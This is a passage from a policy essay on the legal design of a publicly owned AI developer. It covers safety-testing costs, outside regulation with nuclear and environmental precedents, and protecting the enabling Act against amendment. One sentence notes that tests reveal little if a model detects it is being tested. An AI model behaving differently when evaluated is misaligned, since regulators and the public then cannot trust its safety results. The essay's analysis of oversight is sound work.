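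- If the rival has already released its model: 30 million of harm avoided is less than the 50 million cost, so testing is not worth the money.
- If there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will release: (0.5 × 100 million) + (0.5 × 30 million) = 65 million, so the corporation should keep testing.

The argument is much stronger after the rival has released its model than before. Rumours of a release may be wrong, and two developers could each rush because they expect the other to. The standards could let the assessor consider models the public can already use, but never expected ones. Even then, the assessor should be stricter about publishing weights if the rival offers only an online service.

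### What a safety duty cannot do

Requiring evidence of safety in a statute does not provide a method of producing it. Anthropic describes building tests that reliably represent how a model behaves in actual use as an open research problem. More testing only partly helps. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, the corporation would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure. The results would still reveal little about real use if the model detected that it was being tested or if users gave it different tasks.

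The drafters must therefore decide what happens when nobody knows how to test for a serious danger. Under clause 4 the corporation has the burden of proof, so the assessor would have to refuse a certificate. The corporation might then spend 300 million on a training run and be unable to release the model for years. A legislature that would not accept that outcome should set a lower standard in the Act. Otherwise the assessor will come under pressure to pretend that weak evidence is strong.

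A statutory safety duty cannot make an unwilling board careful. Directors could sign their statements after reading only a summary, hire testers who rarely find problems, or reward managers for meeting release dates. The assessor would see the documents the corporation chose to prepare and might not know which questions to ask. At the Port of Auckland, the night shift worked around a rule about staying clear of cranes.

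## Putting the corporation under an outside regulator

The release gate relies on an assessor chosen by an outside regulator. If the government that owns the corporation also appoints and pays the regulator, it has reasons to want a lenient one. A refused certificate could waste a costly training run, embarrass the minister who backed it and delay a model that ministers have promised to hospitals.

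### The case for relying on ownership

Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, warns that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory "may think twice before intervening aggressively". Journalist Brad Stone suspects this is one reason the heads of AI companies seem so willing to offer the government shares. A statutory corporation has no shares that could lose value, but ministers may still want it to succeed for political reasons.

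Others, including supporters of Senator Sanders's bill, see public ownership as a safeguard in itself. A private developer can withhold documents and fight a regulator in court, whereas a government that owns the developer can ask for any document and replace managers who refuse.

The argument that government control makes outside regulation unnecessary works much better for a ministry unit than for an independent corporation. An Act that stops the minister from choosing managers or directing releases removes most of that control. The owner may also know about a danger and hide it, as the British government did in 1957.

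### Windscale and the Atomic Energy Authority

On 10 October 1957, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a site in north-west England that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which also ran Dounreay, operated the site. The fire released so much radioactive iodine that the authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres, according to *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017).

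UKAEA's chairman set up the inquiry under Sir William Penney, a senior figure at UKAEA. According to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, Penney's committee interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported to the chairman. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published a less technical version but kept the original secret. The editor of the journal that later printed the original told Davies that Macmillan feared its findings would endanger talks on nuclear co-operation with the United States. The original report stayed classified until 1988.

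When an MP asked for an independent committee to investigate any future accident, Macmillan replied that the real experts all worked for UKAEA in one way or another (Hansard (1957)). In January 1958, another MP asked about an independent inspectorate for every nuclear site, and the government answered that UKAEA should first study a report on its own safety arrangements (Hansard (1958)). Two weeks later, ministers announced a licensing system in reply to a question about reactors run by "bodies other than the Atomic Energy Authority" (Hansard (1958)).

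UKAEA was exempt from licensing. Lord Mills, the minister of power, told the House of Lords that its work was mainly experimental. He said inspectors would hold up the research unless they were as expert as UKAEA's own scientists and there were many more of them (Hansard (1958)). He proposed that the prime minister direct UKAEA to follow the inspectors' codes "so far as practicable". Reginald Maudling, who took the bill through the Commons, thought it "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about the subject (Hansard (1959)).

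Expertise really was scarce. Even the first chief inspector had worked for UKAEA, according to Hansard (1959). UKAEA also had a strong financial reason to be careful, because its liability for radioactive damage was unlimited, while the bill capped other operators' liability at £5 million per accident unless Parliament decided otherwise. But Maudling's argument about experimental reactors did not apply to Windscale, which produced plutonium and caught fire during what Macmillan called routine maintenance.

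The exemption took decades to end. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* reports that fuel processing came under the licensing law in 1970, when a new company took over that work from UKAEA. UKAEA's remaining sites followed on 31 October 1990, 33 years after the fire, when *The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 (Repeal and Modifications) Regulations 1990* (1990) deleted the words "other than the Authority". Britain's nuclear weapons plants stayed outside the licensing law until 1997.

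A court later fined UKAEA for breaches at Dounreay that all took place during the exemption. Licensing might not have prevented them, but UKAEA would have had to satisfy outside inspectors to keep operating.

A public AI developer could argue, as UKAEA did, that nobody else understands its work. The argument is weaker for AI because experts work at several competing companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An evaluator with access to five developers' models may notice problems that a single developer would miss.

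### Splitting the US Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 Act required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. NRC's *History*, published by the commission's successor as regulator, says the commission tried to keep the industry safe without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". An agency that is also responsible for the industry's growth is likely to consider more requirements excessive.

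Critics called this a conflict of interest. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law dividing the commission, and its two successors began work the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The split separated the regulator of private power stations from the agency that promoted them. But the government's own weapons plants went to the development agency and stayed largely outside the new regulator's authority. A country that sets up an independent AI regulator could make the same mistake if the regulator had power over private developers but not over the government's own.

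### Do public bodies break the rules more often?

The fullest statistical comparison is Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). It uses data from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 American power plants and 1,009 American hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act, and data from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

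They adjusted for differences between states and years, each facility's earlier violations and punishments, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. For power plants and hospitals, they also adjusted for the type of facility, whether it was a major polluter and how often inspectors had visited. For water utilities, they also adjusted for size, age, water source and whether the utility bought its water from a supplier.

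| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Approximate difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Health violations, water | 14% more | 0.02 per utility a year | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, water | 29% more | 0.18 per utility a year | Yes |
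| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | Close to zero | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | 3 percentage points | No |

A high-priority violation usually means a facility has broken a pollution limit, often repeatedly. Only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals had one in a given year, so a rise of one percentage point is a large relative increase.

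Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by arguing that public bodies find rules harder to obey and easier to break than private firms do. A private firm can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, but a public manager may have to persuade politicians to approve the money. A public body can also ask political allies for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) did for the Tellico Dam. Punishing a public body is also harder, because a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close an essential service.

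The argument can be written as a simple rule. A developer runs a required safety test if

T + P < q(1 − a)F + L

Here T is the cost of the test and P the political cost of getting the money for it. On the other side, q is the chance of a fine for skipping the test, a the chance that a political appeal cancels the fine, F the fine, and L the business lost to bad publicity. Some invented figures, in millions, show how two developers facing the same fine could behave differently:

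- Private developer: the test costs 20, and skipping it costs 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 + 10 = 28. It runs the test.
- Public developer: the test costs 20 + 5 = 25, and skipping it costs 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 13. It skips the test.

The fine would have to exceed 100 million before the public developer ran the test, and much of that money would come from taxpayers.

The study measured violations and punishments but not these political pressures, so other explanations remain possible. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility covered by the clean-air data, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant. Local governments also owned most of the public power plants and water utilities, so much of the evidence concerns state and federal officials regulating towns. A national government regulating its own AI developer would be closer to it, which could make the problem worse.

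Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability (Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*). He suggested giving public bodies more help and stronger incentives instead.

### The dispute over water

Other studies of American water differ on whether ownership matters. *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec 2008) used data on every community water system from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership did not generally affect compliance. Systems committed fewer violations where customers or regulators could compare them with others nearby. An earlier version, *Public or Private Drinking Water?* (Kosec and Wallsten 2005), found that public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed contamination limits and private ones to break monitoring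 rules, but that this pattern reversed in systems serving more than 100,000 people.

Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 paper does report several differences between public and private systems, and that its results broadly agree with theirs once they account for differences in method. The matter is still unsettled, because *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* found that private systems generally did worse, although the gap disappeared among larger ones.

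A later study, *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), suggests why the answer depends on which violations researchers count. It used records from 1988 to 2017 and found more health violations at public water systems but more monitoring and reporting violations at private ones. Many private systems had missed a required water sample and never supplied it. Some may therefore have had undetected contamination, and the study did not conclude that public water was less safe.

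Taken together, the water studies do not show that public ownership makes a body break more rules. The finding on clean-air fines is more useful for a drafter, because it suggests that a regulator may be reluctant to use its usual penalty against a public body. As with the missing water samples, an AI developer that never tests whether its model can help with biological weapons will have no failed test to report, so a regulator should treat a missing test as a failed one.

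### Do current AI laws bind a public developer?

The European Union's AI Act clearly covers public developers, because its definition of a provider, the body responsible for an AI system or model, includes a "public authority, agency or other body", even one that charges nothing. Penalties are less certain. For most breaches, each member state decides whether and how much regulators may fine its public bodies, so a government could protect its own developer from fines.

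The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are harder for a national government to weaken because the European Commission enforces them. Member governments can lobby the Commission, but none of them appoints or funds it alone. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can make it restrict or withdraw a model. The Act gives public developers no special exemption from these fines.

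The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If the example corporation supplied one version of a model to hospitals and another to the army, the Act would cover the hospital version but might not cover the army version, much as nuclear licensing did not cover Britain's weapons plants.

Several American states have passed laws too, but CSIS found that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current state law. California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The example corporation's largest training run, at about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, would exceed the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. It would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so SB 53 would not apply.

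If the corporation trained a larger model, its public ownership might still exempt it from state AI laws. SB 53 applies to "a person" who trains a frontier model, and courts sometimes read such general words as excluding the government. The law also leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Lawyers for a publicly owned developer could look for similar gaps in the New York and Illinois laws, so it would be unwise to rely on any of the three laws to cover such a developer.

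Revenue thresholds create another gap. California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The example corporation has sales of 800 million, so it would qualify if one unit of its currency were worth a dollar. But if the government gave it a larger grant instead of contracts, its sales would fall to 300 million, and it could argue that a grant is not revenue. Even if it did qualify, New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would be 0.05 per cent of its budget.

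A federal corporation would have a further defence, because American states generally cannot regulate federal bodies without clear permission from Congress. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not make federal facilities, including TVA's power plants, obtain state air-pollution permits. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities comply in the same way as private ones. An AI corporation's Act should include a similar rule from the start.

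### Penalties that work on a public body

A stop order is harder for a finance ministry to cancel out than a fine. In the early 1970s, British nuclear inspectors stopped the construction of reactors at Hartlepool because one of them was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the nationalised electricity utility a great deal, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The utility worried about more late demands, which led to a new requirement for a safety report before construction. The inspectorate had no licensing power over UKAEA's reactors at the time.

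In the earlier example, the public developer skipped a test that would have cost it 25 million in money and political effort. Suppose it faced a 60 per cent chance of a stop order that stayed in force and cost it 50 million in lost income. The expected cost of skipping the test would then be 0.6 × 50 + 5 = 35 million, which is more than the 25 million cost of the test, so the developer would run it.

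Stop orders have limits. One British inspector noted that withholding permission to start a reactor has little effect once the operator has shut it down permanently. An order would be just as useless against an AI developer that had already published a model's weights. A regulator may also hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals rely on, so it should be able to block a new version or a dangerous function while the rest of the service continues. And a legislature can overrule the regulator, as Canada's did over the Chalk River reactor.

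Personal liability affects managers directly, as it did the chief executive of the Port of Auckland. It would be a much weaker deterrent if the corporation could pay a director's fine or buy insurance to cover it, so the Act should forbid both. Prosecutions are also slow, and a manager may have left long before one ends.

Customers and opposition politicians can act on published findings, but only if the regulator can publish them without the owner's consent. Penney's committee reported within about two weeks, but the public waited more than 30 years for the full text. Publishing the corporation's results beside those of private developers would also help, since Wallsten and Kosec found better compliance where such comparisons were possible.

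An independent audit can reveal that the corporation never ran certain tests. CSIS reports that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while Illinois kept it. The regulator should choose the auditor, as it chooses the release assessor, and change firms every few years.

Lawsuits by outsiders are the main protection against a regulator that will not act. Citizens, not a regulator, sued TVA over the Tellico Dam. But people can sue only over breaches they know about, and few can afford a long case about AI testing. The Act could let a court order the corporation to pay the legal costs of anyone who brings a reasonable case, even if they lose.

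### A regulator clause for the example corporation

The example corporation's Act could provide that:

1. The corporation must obey every law on AI safety to the same extent as a private developer, even if it falls below a law's size or revenue threshold.
2. The corporation's responsible minister may not appoint, fund or instruct the regulator. The legislature must approve the regulator's budget three years ahead and pay each year's money 12 months in advance.
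3. The regulator may inspect any model, record or computer without notice, including during training. It must treat a missing safety test as a failed one.
4. The regulator may stop a training run, test, internal use or release immediately. The corporation may appeal to a court but not to a minister.
5. The regulator must publish its findings within 30 days. Only a judge may allow it to withhold details, for up to six months at a time, if publishing them would help someone cause serious harm.
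6. Nobody may decide a case about the corporation within three years of working for it.
7. Anyone may complain to the regulator, which must publish a decision within 60 days. If it fails to do so, a court may order it to decide.
8. Clauses 1 to 7 apply to military work, but inspectors with security clearance must carry out those inspections.

Clause 2 bars a minister from asking the regulator to approve an unsafe model or to block a safe one that embarrasses the government. The minister could still put pressure on the regulator through cabinet colleagues, so the regulator's members would need the same protection against dismissal as the corporation's directors.

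Lord Mills's objection about the size of the inspectorate still has some force, because the regulator would need people who could read training records and design their own tests. Employing sixty specialists at 400,000 each, the average cost of the corporation's own staff, would take 24 million a year, about half the income the corporation would lose in a three-month delay. Some of the best candidates would come from the corporation, and Clause 6 would let the regulator hire them to inspect private developers first.

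Clause 8 would meet the most resistance, because the armed forces may not want civilians to know what their models can do. Britain brought its weapons plants under the civilian nuclear inspectorate in 1997, so secrecy need not rule out inspection. The regulator could publish how many military models it had inspected and how many it had stopped, and give the details to a legislative committee in private.

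## Protecting the Act against later amendment

The outside regulator can stop the corporation from releasing a model, and a court can stop the responsible minister from interfering, but neither can prevent the legislature from amending the enabling Act. A government with a majority could suspend the release gate, replace the board or sell the corporation, in some countries within a week.

### Why one parliament cannot bind the next

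In Britain and New Zealand, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and courts do not normally strike down its Acts. This is called parliamentary sovereignty. On the orthodox account, which Oakley (2024) takes from the English jurist A. V. Dicey in *Does Content Count?*, each new Parliament has the same unlimited power as the last. If the Parliament of 2027 enacted that nobody may ever repeal the release gate, the Parliament of 2031 could repeal both that provision and the gate.

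A later Act can also override an earlier one by accident. For example, an Act on hospital waiting lists might let the health ministry put "any publicly owned AI model" into service. This would conflict with an earlier requirement that models be certified first, and courts usually follow the later Act. Since 2002, English judges have made an exception for a few statutes they consider constitutional, but an Act about one AI developer would probably not qualify.

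Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring any later Act to name the section it overrides. The Canadian Bill of Rights of 1960 uses this device. A determined majority can still override the section, but legislators will know they are voting to do so.

### Rules about how to change the law

Entrenchment makes a law harder to change than ordinary law, usually by requiring a larger majority or a referendum. Lawyers disagree about whether a sovereign parliament can bind itself this way. Those who think it can argue that Parliament may change the "manner and form" of law-making, the steps a bill must go through, even if it cannot limit what later laws contain. On this view, if Parliament defines "Parliament" as a two-thirds majority for one purpose, a bill for that purpose that wins only 55 per cent of the vote does not become an Act.

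Courts have enforced such rules. In 1932 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, held that New South Wales could not abolish its upper house without the referendum that an earlier state law required. In 1952 South Africa's highest court struck down a law that removed mixed-race voters from the common electoral roll, because it had been passed without the required two-thirds majority. The government then enlarged the Senate and filled it with supporters to get its two-thirds majority in 1956, and the courts accepted the result.

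These cases are weaker precedents than they look, because both legislatures took their powers from a higher law passed in London and the courts were enforcing that law. As Oakley explains, the legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy accepts rules that give a parliament an additional way to legislate, but rejects supermajority rules because they take power away from it.

New Zealand has come closest to settling the question. Six provisions of its electoral law, including the voting age, need a 75 per cent vote in Parliament or a referendum to change. In a 2018 case about prisoners' voting rights, the government's lawyer conceded that an Act passed in breach of this rule would have no effect. The Supreme Court remarked that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability" but left the point undecided.

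### Countries with a supreme constitution

Where a written constitution ranks above ordinary law, as in Germany and the United States, courts can strike down an Act that breaches it. This helps a public corporation only if the constitution protects that corporation. The Tennessee Valley Authority has existed since 1933, but Congress could abolish it by an ordinary vote. A constitution can also override protections in an Act, as it did for the federal trade commissioners in *Slaughter*.

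Writing a corporation into the constitution gives it more security, though how much depends on how hard the constitution is to amend. Mexico's constitution sets the basic status of the state oil and electricity companies. A 2013 amendment turned them towards commercial operation and opened their markets to private firms. In 2024 a new majority amended the constitution again to put the companies' public role first.

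### Chalk River

Canada also has a supreme constitution, but its nuclear licensing law is an ordinary Act. In December 2007 Parliament took two days to set aside part of a reactor's licence.

The reactor, at Chalk River in Ontario, was 50 years old and belonged to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Its cooling pumps had to keep running even if an earthquake cut the power. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the regulator, had renewed the licence in 2006 partly because it understood that AECL had completed seven safety upgrades. In November 2007 the Commission's staff found that two pumps were not connected to the earthquake-proof emergency supply. AECL kept the reactor shut after routine maintenance.

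Chalk River made about half the world's raw supply of medical isotopes, the radioactive materials doctors use to find tumours, blood clots and heart disease. Hospitals could not stockpile the main one, because half of it decays every 66 hours. The Ad Hoc Health Experts Working Group on Medical Isotopes (2008), in *Lessons learned from the shutdown of the Chalk River reactor*, included doctors' accounts of rationing across Canada and almost no isotopes in Saskatchewan. One department might have enough for six patients when it had booked fourteen. In an American survey during the shutdown, 84 per cent of respondents said it had affected their facility.

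According to the chronology in the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), AECL first proposed to restart with one pump connected, then agreed to wait for both, then returned to one. On 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked the commission's president, Linda Keen, for an immediate hearing. Keen replied that AECL had not yet applied, and AECL promised the paperwork by 13 December. On 10 December the cabinet prepared a formal directive requiring the commission to consider patients who depended on isotopes. The directive reached Keen at 11 the next morning, and the government introduced a bill that afternoon.

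MPs questioned both sides until late that night. A senior official at the commission estimated that connecting one pump would make a damaging accident about 100 times less likely than connecting none, and connecting both would make it 1,000 times less likely, so one pump would leave ten times the risk of two (House of Commons Hansard). Keen warned that AECL would be "self-regulating its own reactor", which she called unprecedented in Canada. The MP Carolyn Bennett was "extraordinarily uncomfortable" about overruling a regulator that Parliament had created to make such votes unnecessary (House of Commons Hansard).

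Parliament of Canada's *An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (2007) became law on 12 December. It let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps, but "only if it is satisfied that it is safe to do so". An MP had suggested a clause preserving the commission's other powers, and the final Act contained one. The government had no majority, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass* reported that all parties supported the bill. The reactor was running again by 16 December.

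The government had a strong case. Patients were being harmed, the accident was unlikely, and the exemption was short and narrow. But the Act may have saved little time. Keen told MPs that the commission could decide about a week after receiving a complete application. If AECL had met its own deadline, a decision would have come around 20 December, eight days after the Act. That estimate may have been optimistic. Talisman International's independent review, *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* (2008), found that staff on both sides had thought a quick solution unlikely.

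The Act's greatest weakness was that it let AECL judge its own safety just after the regulator had found that AECL had not finished a safety upgrade. Parliament could have asked an outside engineer to make that judgement.

Talisman also found faults that made the clash more likely. The licence was so unclear that AECL's managers did not think it required the connections. Some commission staff knew the connections were missing but had not told their superiors. The commission also had no procedure for deciding whether a reactor could run safely for a short time outside its approved conditions. An AI regulator needs a similar procedure, with a deadline of a day or two, because a legislature is more likely to step in when the regulator cannot decide quickly.

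### The removal of Linda Keen

On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that the shutdown had cast doubt on her "fundamental good judgement". Keen replied with an eight-page letter and 27 pages of detail. She pointed out that Lunn had alleged no misconduct and asked for an independent inquiry. On 15 January 2008, shortly before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee, the cabinet removed her as president but left her on the commission at about the same salary.

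Ministers argued that Keen knew how serious the shortage was but failed to use the commission's power to act on its own initiative. According to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*, AECL maintained that the commission had known about the pumps for months and chose to force a crisis.

Keen sued and lost. The nuclear safety Act protected commissioners, who held office "during good behaviour", but did not mention the presidency. In April 2009 the Federal Court judge Roger Hughes ruled that Keen had held that post "at pleasure", so the cabinet needed no proof of misconduct. It only had to give her notice and a chance to respond, which it did. Hughes added that if the stronger protection had covered the presidency, the government's treatment of her would have shown "a clear lack of fairness".

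Keen later told a parliamentary committee that the ruling made the head of Canada's nuclear regulator a political appointee. When the next shutdown became unpopular, her successors had reason to remember what had happened to her. This mistake is easy to avoid in a new Act, which should protect the posts of chair and chief regulator as firmly as ordinary membership.

### The exemption for Tellico

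The US Congress went further for the Tellico Dam. After the Supreme Court stopped TVA from completing it in 1978, Congress created a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act if the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. The dam was almost complete, but the committee judged that its benefits would not justify even the cost of finishing it.

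The dam's supporters then added an exemption to a bill funding energy and water projects. The House accepted it without debate, and the Senate approved it 48 to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September despite his objections, and TVA closed the gates in November.

The fish survived elsewhere, so the exemption did less harm than the court had feared, but it is still a worrying precedent. Congress had designed a careful procedure, disliked the result and bypassed it through a spending bill that few members wanted to defeat. The Canadian exemption expired after 120 days, but this one had a lasting effect because nobody was going to remove a finished dam.

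### New Zealand's water clause

In 2022 New Zealand's Labour government was moving water services from local councils to four new public bodies, and many people feared that a later government would sell them. Labour proposed to entrench public ownership by requiring a 75 per cent vote in Parliament to change it, the threshold used for electoral law, but the opposition parties would not support the proposal.

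The Green MP Eugenie Sage then proposed a lower threshold. Her amendment to the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Water Services Entities Bill* (2022) would require 60 per cent of all members, or a majority in a referendum, to repeal the ownership section. Parliament's rules required such a proposal to pass by the same majority it would impose on a later repeal. Labour and the Greens together had just over 60 per cent of members, and on 22 November they passed it by 74 votes to 43 during a sitting under urgency, which shortens debate.

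Eight public law academics objected in an open letter that the clause extended entrenchment from the basic rules of democracy to "a matter of contested social policy". Ministers soon called the clause a mistake, and on 6 December Parliament removed it by 104 votes to 10. RNZ's *Parliament tightens procedures around entrenchment of laws* (2023) reported that Parliament changed its rules that year so that MPs must send any entrenchment proposal to a select committee, which has to invite public comments.

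The clause might have mattered very soon. After the 2023 election, the new governing parties held 68 of 123 seats (55 per cent), six short of the 74 votes needed to reach the threshold. That government repealed the water legislation, according to Russell McVeagh's *Select Committee reports back on the third and final bill*. If the clause had been in force, the government would have had to win over opposition MPs, hold a referendum or risk a court case.

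It might also have had the easier option of using a simple majority to repeal the clause first and then the ownership section, because the clause protected the section but not itself. Some British judges have suggested that courts should not allow this two-step evasion, but a careful drafter would entrench both provisions.

### The democratic case against entrenchment

David Seymour, leader of New Zealand's ACT party, told NZ Herald that voters must be able to reverse rules they dislike by electing a new Parliament. Paul Goldsmith of the National party asked how Labour and the Greens would have reacted if National had entrenched its criminal sentencing policy. The New Zealand Law Society's *NZLS statement on the Water Services Entities Bill* called the clause undemocratic because it tied future governments to a contestable policy. In 2016 Parliament rejected a bill to entrench public ownership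 of Kiwibank, a state-owned bank, partly for similar reasons.

These objections apply to most of an AI developer's Act. Voters may reasonably decide in ten years that the developer costs too much, or that private firms do the job better. The founders will also make mistakes. A legislature that had entrenched a computing threshold in 2024 would have had to correct it within months, and would have needed a supermajority to do so.

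A few provisions have a better claim to entrenchment. Oakley argues that courts should enforce entrenchment only where it protects representative democracy, because Parliament's own authority comes from elections. A ban on ministers directing what the corporation's models tell voters about parties and elections might meet that standard, as might the ban on mass surveillance if it protected people who organise against the government. Public ownership would not meet it. Courts could still read an entrenching clause narrowly, as New Zealand's Supreme Court did when it held that the entrenched electoral rules protected the voting age but not prisoners' right to vote.

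A democratic argument also supports making the release gate fairly hard to remove. Publishing a dangerous model's weights constrains future voters more than any statute does, because they can never undo it. Delaying the release leaves them free to choose either way. This argument supports a waiting period before anyone can weaken the gate, but not a permanent veto for 34 per cent of legislators.

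### Whom each protection binds

Other protections are weaker than entrenchment. Some restrain only ministers, and others let the legislature amend the Act but make doing so slower or harder.

| Protection | Whom it binds | How a determined government gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period before dissolution | Ministers | Passes an Act, or cuts the grant |
| Advance notice and impact reports | Ministers and, through parliamentary rules, legislators | Votes to suspend the rules |
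| Supermajority clause in an ordinary Act | Perhaps the legislature | Repeals the clause first, or changes who votes |
| Constitutional clause | Ministers and the legislature | Amends the constitution |
| Treaty or joint ownership | The state, in its dealings with other states | Withdraws, or breaks the treaty |
| Contracts and bonds | The government and the corporation, as parties | Pays compensation |

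The Act that created ARIA, the British research funder, bars ministers from dissolving it by regulation for ten years, until February 2032. Without this provision, ministers would have needed a new Act to dissolve ARIA, so its main effect is to give them a quicker way to do so after 2032. Parliament can still abolish ARIA at any time. An AI developer's Act could omit any power to dissolve the corporation.

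**Treaties and joint ownership.** Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty in 1970 to develop uranium enrichment together, which led to the company Urenco. When the British government announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its one-third share, it needed its partners' agreement, and the plan stalled. If three governments owned an AI developer, all three could be required to agree before its release gate was weakened. If each had a 30 per cent chance of wanting to weaken it in a given decade, and each decided independently, the chance that all three would want to would be 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The actual chance would be higher, because the same foreign rival could alarm all three at once. Each government could also veto useful changes, which would be a serious handicap in a field that moves this fast. British courts would still apply an Act of Parliament that broke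 the treaty.

**Contracts and bonds.** In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises, but the new law stayed in force. The corporation's contracts with hospitals could likewise promise compensation if a later law weakened its safety duties. A payment of 100 million would make a finance ministry hesitate, although taxpayers would pay it. Bonds are less suitable because lenders care mostly about repayment and might welcome the early release of a model.

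**Notice and impact reports.** A waiting period gives opponents time to organise and experts time to read the bill. It would have made it much harder to pass the Tellico exemption unnoticed. In a country with parliamentary sovereignty, however, courts would be very reluctant to stop a bill because a minister had skipped the impact report, so the requirements should also be in the legislature's procedures. A majority can suspend those procedures, but it has to do so in public.

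### What survived the sale of an Australian laboratory

Australia founded the Commonwealth Serum Laboratories in 1916 to make vaccines and other medicines. They became a statutory corporation in 1961 and a government-owned company in 1991. In 1994 the government sold the company, by then called CSL, on the stock market for about A$300 million.

Some duties outlasted the sale because Parliament wrote them into the sale legislation, which required CSL's constitution to limit the votes of large foreign shareholders in choosing directors and to restrict the disposal of core facilities, such as those for processing blood plasma. Other public services survived because the government paid for them. Australia still obtains snake antivenoms and access to pandemic influenza vaccine from the group under a contract signed in 2020, worth about A$1 billion over more than a decade. But CSL no longer has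 a general public purpose, and the government can no longer use its power as owner to ask for an unprofitable product.

An AI developer's safety duties could disappear in the same way if the Act imposed them on "the corporation" and a later government sold the models to a private firm. The Act should therefore attach the release gate and the prohibitions to the models, so that they bind whoever holds the weights. A later Parliament could remove that rule as part of a sale, but it would have to do so explicitly, and potential buyers would know the issue was politically sensitive.

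### A private developer's promise

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while competitors carried on.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the promise, judged whether circumstances had changed, and released itself from it, and outsiders had no vote. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks, but it does not prevent the changes.

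A government would need a majority in the legislature to drop the same commitment from the example corporation's Act, and the opposition could question ministers before the vote. That is an advantage, though the whole process can take just two days, as it did in the Chalk River case. Ministers would probably use Anthropic's argument too, with a foreign power in place of the competitors, and legislators might find it more persuasive coming from a government responsible for national defence.

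### An amendment clause for the example corporation

A section on later changes to the example corporation's Act might read:

1. No later Act overrides the release gate, the prohibitions, the regulator's powers or the rules on removing directors unless it names the section concerned.
2. A minister who wants to change any of these must publish the draft bill 60 days before introducing it, with separate reports from the regulator and the corporation on its likely effects.
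3. In a declared emergency, the minister may skip the 60 days for a bill that suspends a named requirement for up to 120 days. The regulator must give evidence before the vote and keeps all its other powers. An independent expert, never the corporation, must judge whether it is safe to proceed.
4. Nobody may dismiss, demote or cut the pay of a director or regulator for giving evidence on such a bill.
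5. If the government sells or dissolves the corporation, the release gate and prohibitions bind whoever receives its models. Nobody may transfer the weights until the regulator has approved the recipient.
6. Changing the bans on mass surveillance and on directing political answers requires a two-thirds vote or a referendum. The same majority is needed to change this clause.

Clause 3 follows the Canadian exemption but takes the decision on safety away from the operator. The corporation could make such emergencies rarer by keeping an older, certified version of each hospital model ready. If the regulator then suspended the newest version, doctors would use a slightly worse tool for a few weeks, and ministers would find it much harder to argue that patients could not wait.

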